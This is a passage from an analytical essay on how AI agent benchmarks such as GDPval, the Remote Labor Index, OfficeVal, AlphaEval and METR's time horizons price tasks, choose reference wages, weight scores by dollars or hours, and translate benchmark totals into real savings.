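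Clients or providers cancelled 11.1% of the projects. Jørgensen counted 14.0% as failed, meaning that the project was cancelled or the client rated the work 3 or lower out of 10. Some projects were cancelled for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as the client no longer needing it, while some clients gave high ratings but complained in their comments.

Jørgensen then estimated how each factor known at the start affected the odds of failure, with the others held constant. A project with ten times the price had 1.91 times the odds. That would raise a 14% risk of failure to about 24%.

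This is some of the best evidence that price rises with difficulty, at least if difficulty means the risk that a person fails. Providers had asked for these prices and clients had accepted them, which isn't true of OfficeVal's price labels. But the relationship is fairly weak, since a tenfold increase in price less than doubles the risk. Among projects above $1,000, the same increase multiplied the odds of failure by only 1.48.

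Other factors mattered more. If the client and provider had worked together before, the odds of failure were 83% lower, which would reduce a 20% risk to about 4%. A client's good record was associated with about as large a reduction as a provider's. Whether a job fails therefore depends a lot on who is involved, which neither the brief nor the price shows.

Projects that went to low bidders also failed more often. In a subset of 111,487 projects that cost at least $100 and had more than one bidder, bids 25% below the average were associated with 9% more failures among equally skilled providers, which would raise a failure rate of 20% to about 22%. The winner's curse could explain this, but the bids weren't assigned at random, so clients who chose low bids may also have been harder to work with.

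UpBench and the Remote Labor Index leave out failed jobs, but their payouts may still include some of the cost of failures on other jobs. If vWorker's providers earned nothing from failed projects and spent as long on them as on successful ones, they would have to charge about 16% more for the successful projects to make up the lost income.

### Using these lessons for benchmark hours

The typical software overrun can't simply be added to the hours in a benchmark. Software estimators predict how long work will take, often before the client has settled all the details, whereas freelancers in the Remote Labor Index reported hours for work they had already finished. An animator looking back on a project knows about the render that crashed and the scene that had to be redone, which an advance estimate would probably have missed.

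Recalled hours can also be wrong. The animator may forget short sessions, or remember the 20 hours originally quoted better than the 27 hours the job took. People also tend to round. Shape of Code reports that round numbers are common in almost all datasets that compare estimated and actual times for short software tasks. It is hard to say whether these errors make benchmark hours too high or too low overall.

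GDPval's reviewers hadn't done the task themselves, but they could see the finished deliverable, so they should disagree less than Aranda's participants, who had only a description of an unbuilt program.

Software estimators' practice of calibrating against finished work also applies to benchmark tasks. Researchers could choose 30 tasks from a benchmark, ask experts how long each one takes, and then time other professionals doing them. If the tasks typically took 1.2 times as long as the experts estimated, the researchers could multiply all the benchmark's estimates by 1.2. OfficeVal has already timed its workers, so its researchers would only need to collect the estimates, preferably from people who haven't seen the recorded times.

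The same test would give a realistic range for each price. Experts are bad at judging such ranges. Aranda's participants thought their estimates might be off by 26% on average, yet even in the group that saw no guess, the longest estimate was nearly four times the shortest. Jørgensen recommends basing ranges on past errors instead. If 80% of the timed tasks took between 0.6 and 2.5 times the reported hours, a task reported at four hours would have an 80% range of 2.4 to 10 hours. At $45 an hour, its price of $180 would become a range of $108 to $450.

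The total for a whole benchmark can be much more precise than the estimates for single tasks if their errors are independent. If each of 220 equally expensive tasks is typically off by 60%, the total is typically off by only about 4% (60% divided by the square root of 220). A few very expensive tasks would make the total less precise. As with payouts, errors in the same direction don't cancel, so if every expert leaves out the last fifth of the work, the total will be 20% too low.

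## Choosing the wage

An evaluator imputes a price by multiplying hours of work by a reference wage. Several wages are defensible for the same job, and the highest can be ten times the lowest, so the price can be wrong even when the hours are right.

### Candidate wages

Each of these rates answers a different question about what an hour of work costs.

| Reference wage | Question it answers |
|---|---|
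| National median for the occupation | What does a typical worker in this occupation earn? |
| Percentile range | How much does pay vary within the occupation? |
| The expert's market rate | What would the person who did this task charge? |
| The employer's fully loaded cost | What does an hour of an employee's work cost the employer? |
| A firm's billing rate | What would a client pay a law firm or consultancy for the hour? |
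| A freelancer's rate | What would a client pay someone hired online? |
| The local wage | What does the hour cost in the place where companies would send the work? |

The US government publishes the national median wage for hundreds of occupations, and an evaluator can't adjust it to get a more impressive total. GDPval uses it, but Patwardhan and colleagues say it probably understates the market cost of their experts, whom they recruited for their extensive experience. Some had worked at Goldman Sachs or large law firms, where pay is usually far above the median.

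The median wage is still the right estimate of what ordinary workers earn for this kind of work. It is too low as an estimate of what an employer would pay for work as good as the expert's, which is the standard GDPval sets for AI deliverables.

The gap between a wage and a billing rate can be even larger. The corporate lawyer in Brand and Burnham's example could bill at more than three times the average American lawyer's hourly wage.

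Location matters most for work that companies can easily move. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares what AI models and people cost per correct answer, prices a customer-service request at $2.06, using a US wage of $20.59 an hour and an average of six minutes per request. But many companies send this work to countries where pay is lower. If a worker there earns a third as much, the request costs about 69 cents. An AI system that handles it for $1 would then cost less than an American worker but more than the person the company would otherwise have hired.

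### What METR assumes for engineers

METR, a research group, has used some of the highest wages. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it took the average salary of a Google engineer at level L4, one step above entry level, and divided it by 2,000 hours a year to get $143.61 an hour. That is about $287,000 a year, so the figure probably includes bonuses and shares. American computing and mathematical workers average about $52 an hour, judging by their total wages and employment.

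METR used its wage figure to show how cheap AI agents were in early 2025. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than 10% of what the engineer would have cost. The high wage exaggerates the difference, but at $52 an hour those runs would still cost less than about 28% of the human cost.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a newer METR calculation in which the wage matters more. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to make one piece of heavily optimized code 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. It then estimated how much one could spend on an AI agent before people became the cheaper way to get further improvements. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300 for the six models it tested.

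At $52 an hour, the human labor for a 1% improvement would cost only about $830, so people would become the cheaper option sooner. METR also stresses that the 16-hour estimate is very uncertain.

METR's payments suggest that its assumed wages are realistic for skilled contractors. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, to do its benchmark tasks, and paid developers in its study of AI assistance $150 an hour. But contractors have to cover their own benefits and unpaid time between contracts, so an employee doing the same work would normally earn a lower wage.

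Any comparison between AI and human costs depends on the wage chosen. A LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks at their 50% time horizon. If the wage were a third as high, the same AI cost would be about 9% of the human cost.

### Matching the wage to the worker

The hours and the wage should describe the same person. METR compared how long its staff and outside contractors took to fix issues in its code. A staff member who maintained the code fixed one issue in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81 minutes, and both solutions received full marks. At $143.61 an hour, the fix costs $12 based on the staff member's time and $194 based on the contractor's.

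On the four issues that both contractors and staff attempted, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long because the staff already knew the code. Four issues are too few to give a typical ratio. Multiplying a contractor's hours by a staff engineer's salary would not give the actual cost of using either one.

GDPval has a milder version of this problem, because it multiplies veteran experts' hours by the median worker's wage. Suppose an expert who charges $90 an hour writes a report in 4 hours, and a typical worker who earns $50 an hour needs 7. The report costs $360 from the expert and $350 from the typical worker, but multiplying the expert's hours by the typical wage gives only $200.

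If the experts reported how long the tasks would take them, GDPval's prices are too low wherever experience makes people both faster and better paid. To measure the error, somebody would have to time ordinary workers in the same occupations on the same tasks.

### How AlphaEval values its tasks

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, describe a more detailed method. Their benchmark has 94 tasks from seven companies, such as screening résumés, choosing electronic parts and building phone apps. They value each task with this formula:

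value = hourly wage × benefit multiplier × hours

A language model first lists the roles a task needs and estimates the hours for each. People who work in the field then correct the hours. They cut the estimate for the software tasks from 2,458 hours to 946, because several tasks could share some code, but raised the estimate for a set of clinical tasks from 86 hours to 132.

The final total is 2,420 hours. Lu and colleagues put the total before correction at 3,240 hours, but that must be too low, because the original estimates for software, finance and technology research alone add up to more than 3,500.

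The benefit multiplier for US workers is 1.3, which covers costs such as health care, retirement and paid leave. It leaves out overhead such as offices and equipment, so the result is less than the fully loaded cost. Wheeler's estimate for Linux multiplied programmers' salaries by 2.4 to include overhead as well. A wage of $50 an hour becomes $65 with the first multiplier and $120 with the second.

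Lu and colleagues also price every task at Beijing salaries, multiplied by 1.45 to cover compulsory social insurance and annual bonuses. Using wages from the 25th to the 75th percentile, they value the whole benchmark at $154,000–231,000 in the United States and 391,000–570,000 yuan in Beijing, or about $57,000–83,000 at 14.6 cents to the yuan. The same hours of work cost about 2.7 times as much in the United States.

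The ratio varies a lot between fields. Dividing each field's value by its hours gives these hourly costs, including benefits:

| Field | US rates | Beijing rates |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement and operations | $86–130 | $30–31 |
| Software engineering | $65–97 | $18–28 |
| Finance and investment | $62–93 | $30–45 |
| Technology research | $60–90 | $22–35 |
| Human resources | $46–69 | $15–24 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | $44–62 | $18–27 |

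The Beijing range for procurement is narrow because a practitioner set a single rate of 213 yuan an hour.

In the United States, an hour of software work costs slightly more than an hour of finance work, but in Beijing software costs much less than finance. At US rates, software makes up about 40% of the benchmark's total value and finance 32%. At Beijing rates, finance makes up more than 40% and software about 30%. The choice of country therefore changes which tasks count most toward a dollar score, whereas converting dollars into yuan would leave their relative weights unchanged.

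The other choices matter less. Using a US benefit multiplier of 1.2 or 1.4 instead of 1.3 changes the dollar values by about 8%. Widening the wage range to the 10th–90th percentiles gives a total of $128,000–289,000.

### Implied hourly rates

Dividing a benchmark's mean price by its mean hours gives the average price of an hour of its work, even if the prices were not based on a wage.

| Benchmark | Mean price | Mean hours | Price per hour |
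|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEval, US rates | $1,640–2,460 | 25.7 | $64–95 |
| GDPval, full set | $391 | 8.63 | $45 |
| GDPval, public set | $398 | 9.49 | $42 |
| AlphaEval, Beijing rates | $610–890 | 25.7 | $24–34 |
| Remote Labor Index | $633 | 28.9 | $22 |
| OfficeVal | $6.86 | 2.32 | $3 |

The benchmarks cover different kinds of task, such as a lawyer's memo, a freelance animation and an intern's spreadsheet, so the gaps between them don't measure wage differences for the same work. Only AlphaEval's two rows compare identical tasks.

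The $22 may be high even for the freelancers who supplied the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues report that the freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, which puts their average earnings there at about $10 an hour. Their past jobs averaged about 26 hours, not much less than the projects in the index. So the projects seem to have paid more per hour than their usual work, unless the freelancers understated how long the projects took. Some had probably also raised their rates since their first jobs.

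OfficeVal's $3 an hour looks low even for China. AlphaEval's cheapest Beijing work, in human resources, costs $11–17 an hour after removing the allowance for benefits. Human resources staff may be more senior than OfficeVal's workers, but OfficeVal's prices and hours may also come from different people. Zhou and colleagues based some prices on work outsourced online. A specialist with ready-made templates might finish a task at the average price of about 47 yuan in 40 minutes, earning the equivalent of about $10 an hour, but the workers Zhou and colleagues timed were much slower.

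### One task at five wages

Suppose a company wants a small web application for booking meeting rooms, and a competent programmer would need ten hours to build it. The figures above give at least five possible prices.

| Reference wage | Hourly rate | Price of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing software work, low end, with benefits | $18 | $181 |
| Average freelancer in the Remote Labor Index | $22 | $219 |
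| Average US computing worker | $52 | $521 |
| US software work, high end, with benefits | $97 | $970 |
| Google engineer, with benefits at 30% | $187 | $1,867 |

The highest price is about ten times the lowest. The 30% added for benefits is probably too high for the Google engineer, since some benefits, such as health insurance, don't rise in proportion to pay. Without the 30%, the highest price would be $1,436, still eight times the lowest.

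Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks like this one and an agent completes 40 of them. Its score is about $7,200 at the lowest wage and about $75,000 at the highest. In both cases, the agent has produced the same 40 applications and completed 40% of the benchmark by value. A headline with only the dollar total could make a weak agent priced at Google's wages look better than a strong one priced at Beijing's.

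The example also assumes that everyone needs ten hours and does equally good work. If the Google engineer needed only five, the highest price would fall to about $930. This is another reason to take the hours and the wage from the same kind of worker.

### Objections to any wage

A wage reflects scarcity and bargaining power as well as the work itself. If a town has only one hospital, the hospital might pay its nurses 20% less than they could earn elsewhere, because they would have to move to change jobs. The imputed price of a care plan there would be 20% lower, although the patient gets the same plan. If many more people train as accountants, accountants' pay may fall even though their work is just as useful to clients. A national median reduces the effect of conditions in any one town, but it can't correct for weak bargaining power across a whole occupation.

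Wages also rank kinds of work in an order that many people would reject as a measure of worth. At AlphaEval's US rates, an hour of healthcare work is worth about a third less than an hour of finance work. An agent therefore gets more credit for ten hours spent criticizing start-up pitches than for ten hours spent working out patients' visit dates in a cancer drug trial. Teaching raises the same problem, because much of the benefit of a good lesson goes to pupils, who don't pay the teacher.

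These are good reasons not to treat a dollar total as a measure of how much the work matters to society, but they are much weaker when the question is what the work costs. A hospital that needs ten hours of nursing has to pay the nurse's wage, whether or not that wage is fair. An evaluator who wants every hour to count equally can report hours instead.

Another problem is that AI can change the wage. If clients start to use AI for routine translation, translators may have to accept lower pay. The imputed price of a translation would then fall as AI gets better at translating.

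The median wage could also rise. Suppose an occupation has eight people who do routine work for $25 an hour and two specialists who earn $60, so the median is $25. If AI replaces the eight routine workers, the median becomes $60, and the imputed price of every task in the occupation more than doubles, including the routine tasks that nobody pays people to do any more.

### Wages from a base year

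Price indices offer a partial solution. A basic consumer price index fixes the quantities in a shopping basket at their base-year levels, so that only price changes affect it. A benchmark can do the reverse and fix wages, so that only changes in what AI can do affect the score.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 translation tasks of five hours each. In the base year, translators earn $40 an hour and an agent completes 50 tasks, for a score of $10,000. Three years later, translators earn $22 an hour and a better agent completes 80. Its score is $16,000 at base-year wages but $8,800 at current wages, which looks like a decline.

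GDPval already works this way as long as nobody updates its wages, which are from May 2024. That date is early enough to avoid most of the effects of capable agents, but it doesn't predate generative AI, since ChatGPT had been available for about 18 months.

Base-year wages gradually become less realistic, and they are the wrong choice for a company that wants to know what it would pay for the work today. Statistical offices update their baskets from time to time and calculate both the old and new indexes for an overlapping period to link the two. Evaluators could do the same with wages by scoring one set of AI systems under both the old and new rates.

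Setting a base year for the wage still leaves a choice between a median, a freelancer's rate and a fully loaded cost. Given that choice, a range is more informative than a single total if readers know what it covers. AlphaEval's range shows how much pay varies among the middle half of workers. It isn't a confidence interval and doesn't account for errors in the hours.

Overlapping ranges can also be misleading when two AI systems did the same tasks. In AlphaEval, Claude Opus 4.6 delivered work worth $110,000–165,000 when it ran in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and $86,000–129,000 in OpenAI's Codex. A higher wage raises both values together, and the Claude Code version is about 28% ahead at both ends of the range. Uncertainty about the general level of pay therefore doesn't cast doubt on which version did more valuable work.

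Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by publishing each task's hours and occupation alongside its price. A company in Warsaw or Manila could then substitute the wages it would pay.

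## Scores weighted by dollars, by hours or not at all

Evaluators usually score an agent by adding up the prices of the tasks it completed. The sixth premise is that this sum measures economic capability, so that an agent credited with $100,000 can do about twice as much for the economy as one credited with $50,000. Evaluators could instead count the completed tasks or add up the hours those tasks take people, and each of the three methods can rank a different agent first.

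### One formula, three kinds of weight

All three methods use the same formula:

score = sum of (weight × success) ÷ sum of weights

Success is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, or a fraction if the benchmark gives partial credit. With equal weights, the score is the percentage of tasks passed. Weighting tasks by price gives the dollar-weighted score, and weighting them by human hours gives the time-weighted score.

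The table describes an invented benchmark with three jobs. Its last three columns give the score an agent would get by completing only the job in that row.

| Job | Hours | Price | Equal weights | Dollar weights | Hour weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 40 | $400 | 33% | 40% | 87% |
| Contract review | 2 | $400 | 33% | 40% | 4% |
| Logo | 4 | $200 | 33% | 20% | 9% |

An agent that can only do data entry and one that can only review contracts get the same score when jobs are weighted equally or by price, but the data-entry agent scores about twenty times as high when they are weighted by hours. All three scores are valid, but they measure different things. The equal-weighted score is the chance that the agent can do a job picked at random from the set. The dollar-weighted score is the chance that a randomly picked dollar of the clients' spending went to a job the agent can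 do, and the time-weighted score is the same chance for a randomly picked hour of work.

For imputed prices, dollar and hour weights often give nearly the same score. If every task has the same reference wage, the wage cancels out:

sum of (wage × hours × success) ÷ sum of (wage × hours) = sum of (hours × success) ÷ sum of hours

Scores weighted by hours and by dollars can differ only if hourly wages differ between tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hours of legal work at $80 an hour and 100 hours of clerical work at $20. An agent that completes all the legal tasks and none of the clerical ones scores 50% by hours and 80% by dollars.

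### Rankings that depend on the weights

When the Remote Labor Index came out, Manus ranked first by both projects and dollars, although its dollar score was about half its automation rate. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180).

Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-5 in a second setup, in which it operated a computer through the screen. It completed two of the 240 projects (0.8%). Those two were worth $858, the same total as the five that Grok 4 completed.

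These rankings rest on very few projects. Grok 4 completed one more than GPT-5, and their dollar totals differ by $322, less than the price of two median projects. A separate comparison avoids this problem by using the failed projects too. Judges compared two AI deliverables for the same project and chose the one closer to an acceptable result, and Mazeika and colleagues converted these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Grok 4 got 468 and GPT-5 about 436, so Grok 4's work would win about 55% of the time. This is some evidence that Grok 4 was slightly better across the index, but it doesn't show which agent could do more valuable work.

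A single success can matter far more in dollars than in the automation rate. The most expensive project in the index cost $22,500, which is 15.6% of the total value. An agent that completed only this project would have an automation rate of 0.4%, but it would earn thirteen times as much as Manus did.

OfficeVal gives partial credit, so its scores depend less on a few complete successes. Zhou and colleagues weight each task's score by its human hours and, separately, by its price, so the maximum totals are about 232 hours and $686.

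| Worker or model | Average score | Hours credited | Dollars credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 27.8% | 54.5 | $144.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 30.1 | $93.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 34.7 | $106.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 31.3 | $95.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 27.1 | $79.33 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 30.8 | $76.97 |

GLM-5.2 has the best average score of the five models but ranks third when scores are weighted by dollars and fourth when they are weighted by hours. Qwen3.7-Plus leads on both weighted measures. MiniMax M3 has the lowest average and dollar-weighted scores, but its hour-weighted score is higher than GLM-5.2's.

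Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model with the best average quality doesn't necessarily capture the most economically important tasks. This is true arithmetically, and the table shows an example. The table is weaker evidence that Qwen3.7-Plus is the more valuable model. Qwen3.7-Plus leads GLM-5.2 by $13, less than the price of two average tasks, and GLM-5.2's lead in the average score is less than half a task. A different set of 100 office tasks could easily reverse either result.

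### What uneven weights cost in precision

Dollar weights make a score less precise because a few expensive tasks determine much of it. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of completing each task and the outcomes are independent. The variance of its weighted score is then

p × (1 − p) × (sum of squared weights) ÷ (sum of weights)²

With n equal weights, this becomes p(1 − p)/n, the familiar result for a simple percentage. With unequal weights, the score is as precise as an unweighted score from a smaller number of tasks, called the effective sample size:

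effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For GDPval's full set, Patwardhan and colleagues report a mean price of $391 and a standard deviation of $1,297, so the CV is about 3.3 and its square is about 11.0. The effective sample size is 1,320 / (1 + 11.0), or about 110 tasks.

The table gives the same calculation for other weights and benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index and OfficeVal figures are rougher because their CVs are log-normal approximations based on the mean and median.

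| Benchmark | Tasks | Effective size, weighted by hours | Effective size, weighted by dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, full set | 1,320 | 144 | 110 |
| GDPval, public set | 220 | 71 | 67 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | about 32 | about 23 |
| OfficeVal | 100 | about 77 | about 55 |

GDPval's full set has six times as many tasks as its public set, but a dollar-weighted score from it would have an effective sample size only about 1.6 times as large. Most of the loss comes from extreme tasks. Leaving out just the 605-hour task would raise the effective sample size from 110 to about 168.

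For an agent that completes half the work, the 95% margin of error on the full set is about 3 percentage points if tasks are weighted equally and 9 if they are weighted by dollars. So two agents that scored 50% and 56% by dollars might well be equally good.

The estimate for the Remote Labor Index depends on the log-normal approximation. But because the most expensive project makes up 15.6% of the total value, the effective sample size can't be more than 41, whatever the other prices are.

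The formula can overstate the problem when success depends on task size. If every agent is almost certain to fail the 605-hour task, that task adds very little randomness to the scores. But its 6% of the total value is out of reach for now, and the first agent to complete it will appear to make a sudden jump.

Evaluators who care about dollars can add expensive tasks to the test so that no single one dominates the score. This is a better solution than dropping the expensive tasks, which may account for most of the money. Evaluators can also publish the success rate for each price band, such as under $100, $100 to $1,000 and above $1,000. Readers could then see whether a high dollar score came from broad ability or from one lucky project, and could apply weights that suit their own work.

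### How a time horizon works

METR's time horizon also uses human hours, but it comes from a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, not from a total of those hours.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is equivalent to

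chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls with task length. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These imply a β of about 1, so the odds of success are roughly the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. The curve then gives the model about a 66% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one.

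A time horizon depends less on the mix of task lengths than a time-weighted score does. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 has an expected time-weighted score of about 31% on four tasks that take people 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. If a 40-hour task replaces the 8-hour one, the score drops to about 10%, although the agent's horizon is still two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Prices, by contrast, add up across separate pieces of work. A client might pay $2,000 for 100 short product descriptions, and a dollar-weighted score would count that as a large job even if each description took 20 minutes.

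### Recent values and their uncertainty

METR estimates GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 the estimates had reached about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model completed most of the tasks and few long ones were left to test it on.

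In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Stronger models have come out since. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

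METR (2026) estimates that the mix of tasks can shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 improved.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

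The trend is more stable than the individual values, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger people did the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and bias the trend.

### Does human time predict AI success?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems passed it, then compared that estimate with how long the task takes humans.

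Human time strongly predicted difficulty overall, but difficulty hardly changed across tasks that took between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Even where human time correlates strongly with AI success, it leaves a lot of the variation between tasks unexplained. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

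The evidence outside software is mixed. Success fell with human time in GDPval and OSWorld 2.0, but not in the Remote Labor Index. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found a low correlation between human time and success in video understanding. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, in which human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, the curve doesn't cross 50% at a meaningful point, so there is no time horizon to report.

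Another problem is work whose quality a program can't check. METR says agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. In one such task from its November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. A model's horizon on software tasks with automatic tests may therefore be much longer than its horizon on work that has to satisfy a client.

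### Time and price compared

Nguyen and Fithian treat the time horizon as one case of a general method that would work with any outside measure of the tasks. An evaluator could fit the same curve to prices and report the price at which an agent succeeds half the time. If every price were calculated from working time at $50 an hour, a two-hour time horizon would become a $100 price horizon.

Weighting by payouts could change the result, but would make it harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian ask, among other things, whether such a measure has the same objective meaning across tasks. An hour of skilled work meets this test fairly well if the workers have similar skills and background knowledge, but a $500 payout can mean a week's work for one freelancer and a day's work for another.

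| | Human time | Payout | Imputed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator needs | Skilled people to do the tasks, or good estimates | Finished sales, with files that the evaluator may use | Human hours and a reference wage |
| What distorts it | The people's skill and knowledge of the project | The freelancer's country and reputation, and client work outside the task | Errors in the hours and the choice of wage |
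| What it helps to answer | How long a task can the agent usually handle? | What did clients pay for work like this? | What would this much staff time cost? |

OfficeVal lists hours and prices separately, and hours seem to predict failure better. Weighting tasks by hours lowers GLM-5.2's score from 17.9% to 13.0%, while weighting by price lowers it to 13.6%. Prices vary more than hours, so if the two predicted failure equally well, weighting by price would lower the score more.

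After adjustment for this difference in spread, lower scores are about 1.6 to 2.1 times as strongly associated with longer hours as with higher prices for four of the five models. For the fifth, MiniMax M3, hours barely affected the score. For the human workers, hours and prices predicted low scores about equally well. The ratios are approximate and most of the prices are experts' estimates, but the results suggest that hours usually predict a task's difficulty for AI better than price does.

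Time is a poor substitute for price when the question is about money. A company that wants to know which part of its freelance budget an agent could handle needs to know what it pays for each job, because an hour of contract review and an hour of data entry cost very different amounts.

### Work exposed to AI across the US economy

The choice of weights also matters for claims about the whole economy. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimated that tasks exposed to software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, account for about 52% of the US wage bill but 42% of employment.

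To get these figures, Bouquet and Sheffi estimated how people divide their work between tasks. O*NET surveys ask workers how often they do each task, and the researchers converted the answers into times per year, counting a daily task as 260 and one done at least hourly as 2,080. A task's share of an occupation is its count divided by the total for all the occupation's tasks. Multiplying these shares by the number of people in each occupation gives a share of employment, and multiplying them by what those people earn gives a share of the wage bill.

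The gap between 52% and 42% means that exposed work pays about 50% more than other work for the same amount of labor. The 42% is the better measure of how much of the workforce's effort AI could affect, while the 52% is more relevant to a company estimating the market for AI software. Both figures describe exposure, not the share of work that AI can complete on its own.

Weighting by dollars raises the share here, but it lowered the scores in OfficeVal and the Remote Labor Index. The economy-wide dollar weights differ from the employment weights because they account for pay, and exposed tasks are more common in well-paid occupations. In the benchmarks, a task's price depends heavily on its length, and a long task can be harder for an agent even if the hourly rate is low.

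The shares also depend on the assumption that all tasks in an occupation take the same amount of time each time they are done. If an analyst checks messages every hour and spends three hours a day building a financial model, the method gives the messages eight times as much weight as the model. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that this can undercount long periods of concentrated work. The true shares could be higher or lower, depending on whether the longest tasks are the ones exposed to AI.

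## From task prices to money saved or earned

Even with sensible prices and weights, the total price of the tasks an agent completes isn't money that anyone has saved or earned. A claim that a model "earned" some amount could refer to four different sums. Benchmarks report the gross price, which is what clients once paid people for the same projects. A client who switches to the agent saves less than that, because running the agent costs money and somebody has to check its work. The agent's income would be what clients agreed to pay for its work, which might be far less than they paid a person. The value to the client is the price plus the client's surplus, which is how much more the work is worth to the client than it costs.

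Manus's $1,720 on the Remote Labor Index is a gross figure that excludes the cost of generating and checking the work. At launch, the average AI deliverable cost $2.34 to generate and took a judge 11.4 minutes to assess, so 240 attempts would have cost about $560 and needed about 46 hours of checking. At the index's average of $22 an hour, checking would cost about $1,000, reducing the saving to roughly $155. At GDPval's average of $45 an hour, the client would lose almost $900. A real client would also have to check the work without the finished human version that the judges could see.

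### GDPval's savings formula

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar correction for the 220 public GDPval tasks. In their basic scenario, an expert runs the model once and reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, the expert does the whole task by hand. The cost of the model and the review arises every time, but the cost of the expert's own work arises only when the model fails. If w is the model's win rate, then

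expected cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × human cost

The human cost is $361 per task. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a deliverable the first time they saw a task, which comes to $86. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. Patwardhan and colleagues put the human cost at 474 times the cost of running GPT-5, so the model cost was about $0.76. The expected cost is then

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

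The expert's cost of $361 is 1.18 times the $307 cost of using GPT-5, so the nominal 474-fold saving shrinks to about 15% of the expert's cost. Redoing failed tasks accounts for $220 of the $307 and review for $86, so making GPT-5 free would barely reduce the total.

Trying the model first saves money only if

w × human cost > model cost + review cost

At GPT-5's costs, the break-even win rate is about 24%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and trying it first made the average task about 11% more expensive. The table adds the February 2026 result for GPT-5.2 Pro and an imaginary model that never fails, and its last three rows assume GPT-5's running cost.

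| Model | Win rate | Expected cost | Human cost ÷ expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $402 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | $307 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, wins only | 60% | $231 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, wins and ties | 74% | $181 | 2.00 |
| A model that never fails | 100% | $87 | 4.16 |

Today's best models would probably win more often than GPT-5.2 Pro, but they may also cost much more to run than GPT-5 did. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0. At that cost and a 74% win rate, the ratio would be 1.43 instead of 2. No matter how good models get, the ratio can't rise above about 4.2 unless review becomes cheaper.

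### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for errors such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That is about 1.8% of all tasks. If reviewers missed one in ten of these errors, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed error would cancel the whole saving.

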